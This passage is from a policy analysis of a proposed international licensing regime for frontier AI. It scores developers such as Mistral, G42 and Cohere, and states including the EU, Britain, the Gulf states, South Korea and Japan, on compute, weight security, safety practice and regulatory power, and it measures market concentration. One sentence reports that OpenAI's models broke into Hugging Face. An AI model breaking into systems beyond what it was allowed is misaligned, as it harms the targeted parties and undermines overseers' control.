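The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them a year later. In between, the EU delayed other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, matches each power to its article:

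| Article | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and, if necessary, require access to it |
| 93 | Order corrective measures |
| 101 | Impose fines |

Corrective measures include withdrawing a model from the EU market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to RANE (2026). For Google's parent company, 3% is more than $10 billion.

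No American or Chinese law gives a regulator such explicit power to examine a frontier model. But the Act doesn't make developers wait for permission, and the AI Office can only restrict what they do on the European market. It could ban the sale of a model in Europe while the developer kept training and using it elsewhere. Its power over Mistral is weaker still, because even if it ordered the company to stop offering Large 4, the copies that people have already downloaded would keep working.

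The AI Office is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A study by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. They will help but can't replace full-time inspectors.

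So far the AI Office has preferred technical dialogues with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

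The Commission did not name the developers that received requests. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers got no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Nemko Digital reports that Mistral was among the companies that had not answered when the news site Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

The EU still depends on developers to tell it when something goes wrong. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. That was in July, before the powers took effect, so the next serious incident will be a fairer test of them.

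### Who signed the code

| Position on the code | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

The European Commission's published list of signatories includes no Chinese developer. Meta said the code set Europe "down the wrong path", and xAI called the rest of the code overreach, according to TechInformed. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that refuse to sign must still show some other way that they comply with the Act, while signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

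Signing commitments is poor evidence of good practice. Mistral signed all of them and ranked last in the safety index, behind Meta, which refused them all and ranked fourth.

### A home state without a licensed developer

If Mistral stayed out, the EU would have no licensed developer of its own, but it could still be a member in good standing. Trager and colleagues propose certifying states for the quality of their oversight, which a state could demonstrate without having a domestic developer. Similarly, most states that accept nuclear inspections have no nuclear power plant. The EU already supervises foreign developers that sell in its market.

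The EU would also have bargaining power through its market and through ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. A threat to withhold chips would therefore depend partly on European export licenses. In return, the EU would probably want a guarantee that a licensed developer's government couldn't cut off European users, as Washington did in June. Without that guarantee, I find it hard to see why European governments would enforce rules that mostly benefited American companies.

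The EU has a conflict of interest over Mistral, though. An EU-backed fund co-led the company's latest funding round, the French public bank Bpifrance helped finance its data center, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state institution, is buying its computing power. Foreign members might suspect that the EU would go easy on its only candidate, and the strict setting is meant for such cases.

The EU isn't a state, and its members remain responsible for national security. French agencies would therefore have to help Mistral defend its weights against foreign spies, while the AI Office would enforce the AI Act. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for sharing the work. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, have worked alongside those of the International Atomic Energy Agency for decades.

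An AI inspectorate would need a similar agreement. In September the Commission backed the call for an international body to verify compliance, but France, where Mistral has its headquarters and main training site, did not sign it. The EU comes closer to meeting the strict setting than the United States or China, but has not yet shown that it would meet it.

### Britain's institute and its missing law

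Britain's AI Security Institute has had access to more frontier models before release than almost any other government body, but only by agreement. It has no known legal power to demand a model, extend a test or delay a release, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop giving it access. The secret US framework could also end its access to American models.

Britain planned to go further. In December 2024, while the government was preparing a frontier AI bill, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) reported in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* on a meeting of experts about how to write it. They wanted the institute to become more independent of ministers and keep its scientific role. They left open whether a new regulator or existing bodies should enforce the rules.

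Most frontier developers are foreign, so the paper advised Britain to rely on credible assurances from other countries' regulators. Britain would keep an emergency power over any system that could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. The paper also proposed free evaluations and safety certificates for open-weight developers. Mistral would be an obvious candidate, since an evaluation by the institute would give it the outside evidence it lacks.

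No frontier AI act is known to have followed, and the prime minister's Manchester Compact is an international proposal, so Britain has good testers but little power to act on what they find. The United States passed the lenient home-state test with powers almost as improvised, but it had shown in June that it could stop a developer. Britain might be able to use its own export controls on technology leaving London, but it has never tried this on an AI model. Its ability to pass the lenient test is therefore unproven.

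### Which state would answer for Google DeepMind

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its headquarters are still in London, and Britain would like to be involved in any license for Gemini. Under the three tests, Britain has a smaller role than the location of DeepMind's headquarters suggests.

The applicant would be Google, an American company. DeepMind also has a legal entity governed by British law. Google could apply in that entity's name, but the license would then belong to a subsidiary that rents its chips from its parent and can't decide how many it gets.

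Many of Google's AI researchers are in London, as is much of the know-how that RAND thought worth protecting. British officials could visit the office and question the staff. But most of Google's largest data centers are in the United States, where only American authorities could cut the power to a training run or let inspectors in to count chips.

**Control.** Google sets DeepMind's budget and decides when to release Gemini. The US government can give Google orders, and could presumably stop Gemini the way it stopped Claude. Britain's law for blocking foreign takeovers on security grounds dates from 2021 and doesn't cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

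The United States would therefore be responsible for DeepMind, and in practice it already is. CSIS notes that CAISI's agreement to test models before release is with Google DeepMind itself. Google is the signatory of the EU's code of practice.

If the regime relied on incorporation alone, a developer could get a license from a state with no power over its training runs. Suppose Britain qualified as a home state and the United States didn't. Google could apply through its London entity and get a British license for a model trained in Iowa, even though Britain couldn't inspect or stop the training run. Shipowners similarly register their ships in countries with lenient rules. The regime could prevent this by requiring the home state to have power over the training chips.

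Britain should still have a formal role. The United States could hold primary responsibility, while Britain inspects the London offices, reports thefts and departing insiders, and receives the American test results. This would roughly follow the advice of Caputo and colleagues to rely on foreign assurances and keep an emergency power. It would work only if the American assurances were reliable, which Britain can't judge while the American framework is secret.

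### Results

| Mistral | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Passes narrowly on estimates | Fails; too few chips until about 2027 |
| Model weights | Unproven | Fails (publishes) |
| Safety practice | Fails (no known framework) | Fails (F) |

| Home state | Can it inspect? | Can it stop a developer? | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
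| European Union | Yes, by law since August 2026 | Yes, in its own market; not yet tried | Passes | Unproven |
| Britain | Only by agreement | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |

DeepMind's results stay the same, with the United States as its home state. Britain could improve its result by passing a short act that gives its institute the right to demand access and a minister the power to halt a release.

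Mistral could pass every test at the lenient setting within weeks by publishing two documents and its training compute. At the strict setting, money would eventually solve its chip problem, but Mistral would also have to stop publishing its best models, and it considers publishing them the main reason to buy from it.

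## The Gulf states, South Korea, Japan, India and Canada

Mistral could train Large 4 in Europe because it has its own data centers there. Few developers outside the United States and China could do the same at home. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University found that just over 30 states host AI computing power, about one in six worldwide.

A survey of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies recorded where each one offered customers AI chips at the end of 2024. An earlier study by the same researchers separated states whose clouds offered chips powerful enough for training from those with only older chips, which are better suited to running finished models. The newer survey leaves out data centers that companies build for themselves, such as xAI's in Memphis, and counts a state with one modest cloud site the same as the United States. It shows where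 a developer could rent AI chips, but far fewer of those places could support a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. The remaining 10%, roughly, is spread across all other states, including six with some claim to a frontier developer. The training estimates below again count six operations per parameter for each token.

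| State | Chips | Best-documented large model | AI law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s approved in 2025; approved companies exempt from export licenses since July 2026 | Falcon 180B, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP | None known for frontier models |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s approved in 2025 | ALLaM 34B, training total unknown | None known for frontier models |
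| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia chips promised | A.X K1, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Japan | About 13,700 H100-equivalents at SoftBank in mid-2025 | LLM-jp-3 172B, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP | AI Promotion Act, without penalties |
| India | About 38,000 chips in a subsidized pool | Sarvam-105B, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP | Guidelines only |
| Canada | Mostly rented, partly with public money | Cohere's Command A, training total unknown | None; a bill lapsed in 2025 |

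### Whose chips are in the Gulf

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building a data center campus designed to hold 2.5 million AI processors, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). If each processor does the work of 2.5 H100s, the campus would have about 6 million H100-equivalents, more than Google owned at the end of 2025.

Much of the computing capacity planned in the UAE would not count for an Emirati applicant. G42 is to build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain has planned a 500-megawatt data center for xAI. Under the compute test, the chips in these data centers would mostly count for OpenAI and xAI.

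The Gulf companies' own allowance is smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain buy up to 35,000 GB300s (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). If that limit applies to each company separately, each could buy about 87,500 H100-equivalents, enough for 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days but fewer than the roughly 110,000 the strict setting requires.

### The American conditions as an admission test

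Since 2024, the US government has been deciding which Gulf companies can be trusted with frontier-scale computing power, much as a licensing body would.

The early conditions were mostly about China. The Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on condition that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that G42 had already begun to remove Chinese hardware and sell its Chinese investments.

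Later conditions covered operations inside the data center. G42 said its approved chips would run under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance system it designed and the Commerce Department approved (AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*). G42's facilities record activity in real time. A sudden change in computing use might reveal that a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

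A licensing body would want that signal because it could expose an unlicensed run in time to stop it. But G42 monitors its own meters and may one day apply for a license, so a licensing regime would need the readings sent directly to its inspectors.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department put its decisions into a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The UAE as a whole got better treatment for many sensitive goods, but advanced AI chips still need a license unless the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organizations:

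- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

Others can apply, including American companies operating in the UAE. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Successful applicants also face fewer mandatory filings when they invest in American businesses, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

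Some of this would work well in a licensing regime. The list judges companies one at a time, so an untrustworthy company can't qualify just because its state is trusted, and the expiry date means G42 must be reviewed again. A 30-day deadline would also help applicants, though inspectors could hardly confirm SL3 in that time.

The criteria are much weaker. The rule sets no security level and doesn't require a safety framework or outside testing. A case-by-case assessment of American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record, applies only to a separate authorization for military and other sensitive goods. For chips, the rule names the officials who decide but gives them no criteria. The list includes xAI despite its F in the safety index, but not Anthropic, which has the highest grade. The rule gives no reason for the difference, and Anthropic may never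 have asked to be listed.

Unusually, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline to keep their approval, or else apply again. The United States doesn't fully trust their home state, so it has asked them to change their nationality. An international regime couldn't copy that, because the other members would see the strongest member taking their developers.

Critics doubt that G42 deserves even this much trust. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee point to its past business with Huawei and to its chief executive, who once ran an app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he might have to discipline a company he chairs. Il Foglio reports a fear that the chips could be leased to Beijing, which the November rule on data centers serving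 Chinese companies is partly meant to prevent. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

### What the Gulf developers have

In the UAE, one organization has trained a large model and another has published a safety framework. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on 3.5 trillion tokens and published the weights. It promised a safety framework at the 2024 Seoul summit but has no known framework. G42 made the same promise and published its framework in February 2025. The framework sets thresholds for biological and cyber risks and describes levels of protection for G42's weights, so G42 passes the lenient weights and safety settings, unlike Mistral. But G42's known models, such as the Arabic-English Jais,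 are much smaller than Falcon 180B.

Humain's ALLaM, which has 34 billion parameters, was almost certainly trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that amount would have taken 49 trillion training tokens, more than Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

The Emirati and Saudi governments own or control their main developers and could presumably order them to halt a training run. But neither state is known to have a frontier AI regulator with legal powers and some independence from the companies. Both are unproven at the lenient setting.

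The UAE has some experience of outside review. The Financial Action Task Force put it on a list for closer monitoring in 2022 and took it off in 2024, after the government tightened its money laundering controls. An American export control officer also works in the country. The UAE seems willing to accept foreign scrutiny when access to markets or chips depends on it, though nobody has asked it to open a training run to inspectors from several countries.

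### South Korea

South Korea has the most complete set of AI resources in this group. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which would give Seoul some of the bargaining power that ASML gives the EU. In October 2025 Nvidia promised the country 260,000 chips: 60,000 for the internet company Naver and 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai. Fifty thousand of these chips would equal about 125,000 H100s, so a single buyer could meet the strict chip requirement once its share arrived. However, Hyundai and Samsung want theirs largely for factories and cars.

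The government also runs a competition to build a "sovereign" model. In August 2025 it picked five teams, supported them with computing power and data, and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews. One of the two teams it dropped in January 2026 was Naver's, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The reviewers were checking how much of a model comes from someone else's training run, which would also matter for licensing, though whether the model was purely Korean would not.

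SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the survivors, has 519 billion parameters, uses about 33 billion of them for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. This implies about 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a fifth of the lenient threshold. Naver has published a safety framework, but SK Telecom has no known one. The UAE likewise has one developer with a published framework and another with no known one.

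South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to train A.X K1, so they cover no known Korean model. Officials can demand documents, enter a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could easily afford to ignore such a fine, but South Korea narrowly passes the lenient home-state setting because the law provides powers to inspect companies and stop violations.

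### Japan, India and Canada

**Japan.** The telecom company SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, rated at 13.7 exaflops in total, equivalent to about 13,700 H100s. They could perform about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. SoftBank has built a model with about 460 billion parameters but hasn't said how much text it was trained on. If the model uses all its parameters for each token, 3.6 trillion tokens would have taken it past 10^25 FLOP. In the best-documented Japanese run, which is smaller, the National Institute of Informatics trained a 172-billion-parameter model on about 2.1 trillion tokens.

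Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate and give advice but contains no penalties. Japan's main international contribution, the Hiroshima AI Process it launched in 2023, is also voluntary and collects reports that developers write about their own practices. In October 2026 the Process published 31 reports, up from 19 in the first round, with seven from Japanese companies each time (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). An inspector could start from these reports, but Japan has not shown that it can stop a developer.

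**India.** The government subsidizes a pool of about 38,000 chips, which Indian cloud companies rent out. The pool could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days if every chip were an H100 and they could all work on one model, but it mixes chip types and is spread over many sites. The startup Sarvam AI got 4,096 H100s from it for six months, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP in about three months. Its largest model, Sarvam-105B, activates about 10 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which took about a fourteenth of the compute set by the lenient threshold. The government concluded in its 2025 guidelines that India didn't need a separate AI law yet. It has blocked foreign apps, including TikTok, but that power applies to services that reach the public, not to training.

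**Canada.** Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses, released Command A in 2025 with 111 billion parameters. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly the number DeepSeek used for V3, would have taken 10^25 FLOP, so Cohere could have crossed the lenient threshold or fallen far short of it. The Canadian government gave Cohere C$240 million for computing power, which the company is spending at an Ontario data center run by the American company CoreWeave. At the hourly prices used earlier, the money would buy 1.1 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP if all of it went into one training run.

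Cohere has published a safety framework that also describes its security controls, so it passes both lenient document tests. The Canadian government's side of the application is weaker because its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when Parliament was suspended, and its AI safety institute can test models only if developers agree.

### The forum discussed at Évian

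Five days after the United States restricted Anthropic's models, G7 leaders met AI executives over lunch at the June 2026 summit in Évian, France. President Trump came with three cabinet secretaries. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did Meta's chief AI officer and the heads of Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of Britain (Newsday (2026)). The summit's guest states were Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea.

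Altman used the lunch to pitch the international forum that he later described in the *Financial Times*. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the countries and companies were coalescing around the idea, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Lehane's company was promoting the forum, and the other companies didn't immediately comment. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that no binding outcomes emerged.

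The leaders did agree to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, as Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes. Since then the discussion has split into several efforts:

- In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA (Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). That body would be American and belong to the industry.
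- On October 20, G7 digital ministers mentioned a high-level group on frontier AI as one option for improving coordination. They otherwise preferred to use existing bodies, 春夏冬 reports.
- On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

The Paris text comes closest to what the forum was supposed to do. Its signatories want common technical standards for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results. The developers promise mechanisms to shut their models down, including during training and internal use, which goes further than rules that apply only once a model is released. The Dutch version also lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the word does not appear in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published a day earlier.

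The signatories did not commit to a permanent body and agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. Canada, France, Japan and Britain signed, but the other G7 members (the United States, Germany and Italy) did not, nor did Google, Meta or xAI. The forum still didn't exist when the declaration was signed in Paris, nearly five months after the lunch.

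### Whom it would admit, and to what

Lehane described a space for "the different democratic countries". On that reading, South Korea, Japan, India and Canada would be included, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia would be excluded along with China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, instead compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). That board, which he once chaired, includes China and Saudi Arabia but not the UAE. It has no legal power over its members, but they agree to review one another's rules, which is roughly what the strict home-state setting requires.

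In practice the G7 has included fewer states than either model would. At the October meeting, only the G7 and the OECD took part in the discussion of AI security. South Korea and India were invited for the other item, protecting young people online. South Korea, the only state in this group with a law covering frontier training, was therefore absent when ministers discussed how to coordinate on AI security.

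Membership would mainly bring access to models. Lehane hoped the standards would be a path to "continued access to the frontier models". The leaders also discussed a related "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use American models to strengthen their cyber defenses, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). As described, neither idea includes a right to train a model.

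The supplier's government can withdraw access with little notice. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with controls that it did not lift for 18 days, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the lost access. A state with its own licensed developer would still have had a model to use. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made a similar argument to the leaders at Évian, saying that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable.

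No American rule currently stops companies in Canada, Japan, South Korea or India from trying to train a frontier model. The United States enforces its license requirement for advanced chips only for certain groups of countries, and these four aren't among them. A licensing regime that banned unlicensed training runs above 10^25 FLOP would take away that freedom, so these states would probably want the same guarantee against cutoffs as the EU.

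### Results

At the strict setting, compute is unproven for all eight developers below. They fail on weight security because no outsider has publicly confirmed that they meet SL3, and on safety practice because they have no grade in the safety index.

| Applicant | Compute, lenient | Model weights, lenient | Safety practice, lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TII (UAE) | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
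| G42 (UAE) | Unproven | Passes on its own word | Passes |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| Naver (South Korea) | Unproven | Unproven | Passes |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| Sarvam AI (India) | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| Cohere (Canada) | Unproven | Passes on its own word | Passes |

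| Home state | Can it inspect? | Can it stop a developer? | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | As owner | As owner | Unproven | Unproven |
| Saudi Arabia | As owner | As owner | Unproven | Unproven |
| South Korea | Yes, by law | Yes, by law, with tiny fines | Passes narrowly | Unproven |
| Japan | It can investigate, without penalties | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
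| India | Unproven | It can block public services | Unproven | Unproven |
| Canada | Only by agreement | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |

Cohere and G42 could each pass the three developer tests at the lenient setting with a single training run above 10^25 FLOP, and Cohere may already have done one, but neither company's home state passes. South Korea passes, but no Korean developer is known to have done a run that large. To pass, SK Telecom would need to publish two documents and use five times the compute it used for A.X K1, which is modest compared with the chips Nvidia has promised.

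## How concentrated the licensed group would be

Six applicants pass all four tests at the lenient setting, and all are American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. No applicant passes at the strict setting.

The table covers all 27 applicants, and those with identical results share a row. Each cell gives the lenient result first and the strict result second. "Own word" marks a pass that rests on the applicant's published commitments. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the question, and it counts as a failure. All five strict passes on compute rest on outside estimates.

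| Applicants | Home state | Compute | Model weights | Safety practice | Home-state test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | United States | Pass / pass | Own word / fail | Pass / pass | Pass / fail |
| Meta, xAI | United States | Pass / pass | Own word / fail | Pass / fail | Pass / fail |
| Microsoft | United States | Pass / unknown | Own word / fail | Pass / fail | Pass / fail |
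| Amazon | United States | Unknown / unknown | Own word / fail | Pass / fail | Pass / fail |
| Nvidia | United States | Pass / unknown | Unknown / fail | Pass / fail | Pass / fail |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | United States | Unknown / unknown | Unknown / fail | Unknown / fail | Pass / fail |
| Huawei | China | Pass / unknown | Unknown / fail | Unknown / fail | Pass / fail |
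| Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent | China | Unknown / unknown | Unknown / fail | Unknown / fail | Pass / fail |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | China | Unknown / unknown | Unknown / fail | Fail / fail | Pass / fail |
| Mistral | European Union | Pass / fail | Unknown / fail | Fail / fail | Pass / unknown |
| Naver | South Korea | Unknown / unknown | Unknown / fail | Pass / fail | Pass / unknown |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | Unknown / unknown | Unknown / fail | Unknown / fail | Pass / unknown |
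| G42, Cohere | UAE, Canada | Unknown / unknown | Own word / fail | Pass / fail | Unknown / unknown |
| TII, Humain, SoftBank, Sarvam AI | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Japan, India | Unknown / unknown | Unknown / fail | Unknown / fail | Unknown / unknown |

### How many would pass

| Test applied alone | Applicants passing, lenient | Their home states | Applicants passing, strict | Their home states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
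| Compute | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Model weights | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety practice | 11 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Home state | 21 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All four together | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the strict setting, the tests for model weights and home state each remove all 27 applicants. Relaxing any one test to its lenient setting would therefore admit nobody. If the regime took every developer's word on security, all of them would still fail because no home state has shown that it accepts outside inspection. If it stopped asking for outside inspection, they would still fail because nobody has publicly confirmed SL3 for any of them. The members would have to relax both tests to license anyone:

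| Tests kept at the strict setting | Licensees |
| --- | --- |
| All four, or any three | None |
| Compute and safety practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Compute only | The same three, plus Meta and xAI |
| None | The same five, plus Microsoft |

A developer can arrange an audit of its own security, but only its government can admit foreign inspectors. If the United States admitted them, the home-state result would change for 11 applicants, and the same decision by China would change it for seven.

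At the lenient setting, 18 applicants fail the compute test, 18 fail the model weights test, 16 fail the safety practice test and six fail the home state test. Of the 21 rejected applicants, 19 fail at least two tests. Amazon fails only the compute test and Nvidia only the weights test, so dropping the compute test would add only Amazon, and dropping the weights test would add only Nvidia. Dropping either of the other two would add nobody.

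At the lenient setting, the 27 applicants miss 58 passes, 54 of them because evidence is missing. The other four belong to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no known safety framework. If inspectors resolved every unknown in the applicant's favor, at most 23 developers from eight home states would get licenses. The actual number would be lower, since Sarvam's largest known model used about a fourteenth of the compute required, but inspectors with access to training records would probably license more than six.

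All six licensees would be based in the United States, so the US government could stop all of them. It held back models from two of them in June 2026.

### The Herfindahl index on compute

Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. A market with one company scores 10,000, and one with five equal-sized companies scores 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

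The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30% of the market. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. They apply to mergers, not licenses, so they are only a point of comparison here.

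Shares of compute are the natural measure for a license to train models. The newest public figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. They cover five of the six lenient licensees:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share among five | Share squared | Share among three | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 | 38.6% | 1,490 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 | 35.1% | 1,229 |
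| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 | 26.4% | 694 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 | | |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 | | |
| **Index** | | | **2,219** | | **3,413** |

A group of five licensees would be as concentrated as a market of 4.5 equal-sized companies, and a group of three would be as concentrated as one of 2.9. Both would exceed the antitrust threshold for concentration. In the group of three, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have a share of more than 30%.

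Any group of five or fewer developers scores at least 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, however evenly its members share the chips, so a group of five licensed developers would be highly concentrated by American standards.

Microsoft could be a sixth member of the group, but nobody outside the company knows how much compute its own model developers have. If they had only the 15,000 H100s that trained MAI-1-preview, the index would fall slightly, from 2,219 to about 2,210. The index would be lowest, at about 1,815, if they had roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and any more would raise it again. So if the estimates for the other five are right, the index would stay above 1,800 however much compute Microsoft has.

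The estimates could easily be wrong, particularly for Google DeepMind and Meta. If each developer's true chip count lies within Epoch AI's 90% range, the index for five licensees could be from about 2,060 to 2,810. For three, it could be from 3,330, the minimum for three companies, to about 4,070. The ranges don't overlap, so the number of licensees affects the index more than errors in the chip counts do.

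The index also depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models. At the high estimate, these equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and adding them would raise the index for five to about 2,330. Ideally, the calculation would include only chips used for research and training, but only OpenAI's split is known even roughly. About half of its compute went to research and training in 2025.

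### How much depends on the pass mark

The group has three members because the pass mark for safety practice is a C in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute also publishes the numerical score behind each grade, and a developer needs 2.0 for a C and 2.3 for a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32.

DeepMind therefore passes by 0.01 points. If every reviewer's grade in every area counted equally, DeepMind would have failed if two of the seven reviewers had each graded it one step lower in one area, such as C- instead of C. Without DeepMind, OpenAI would have 59% of the licensed compute and Anthropic 41%, and the index would be about 5,180.

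Moving the mark has similar effects. The compute test stays strict in this table, while the other two stay lenient:

| Grade required | Licensees | Index | Equal-sized companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C+ | Anthropic | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| C | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3,410 | 2.9 |
| D+ | The same three, plus Meta | 2,620 | 3.8 |
| None | The same four, plus xAI | 2,220 | 4.5 |

OpenAI's score is 0.02 short of a C+, so raising the required grade to C+ would leave Anthropic as the only licensed developer. Lowering it to a D+ might still not admit Meta, because Meta's framework doesn't guarantee outside testing before release.

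Safety grades come in steps and few developers are near the frontier, so any pass mark will create an abrupt cutoff. A licensing regime could soften this by giving a developer just below the mark a fixed period to improve, or by limiting the size of its training runs instead of refusing it a license.

### What a license would add

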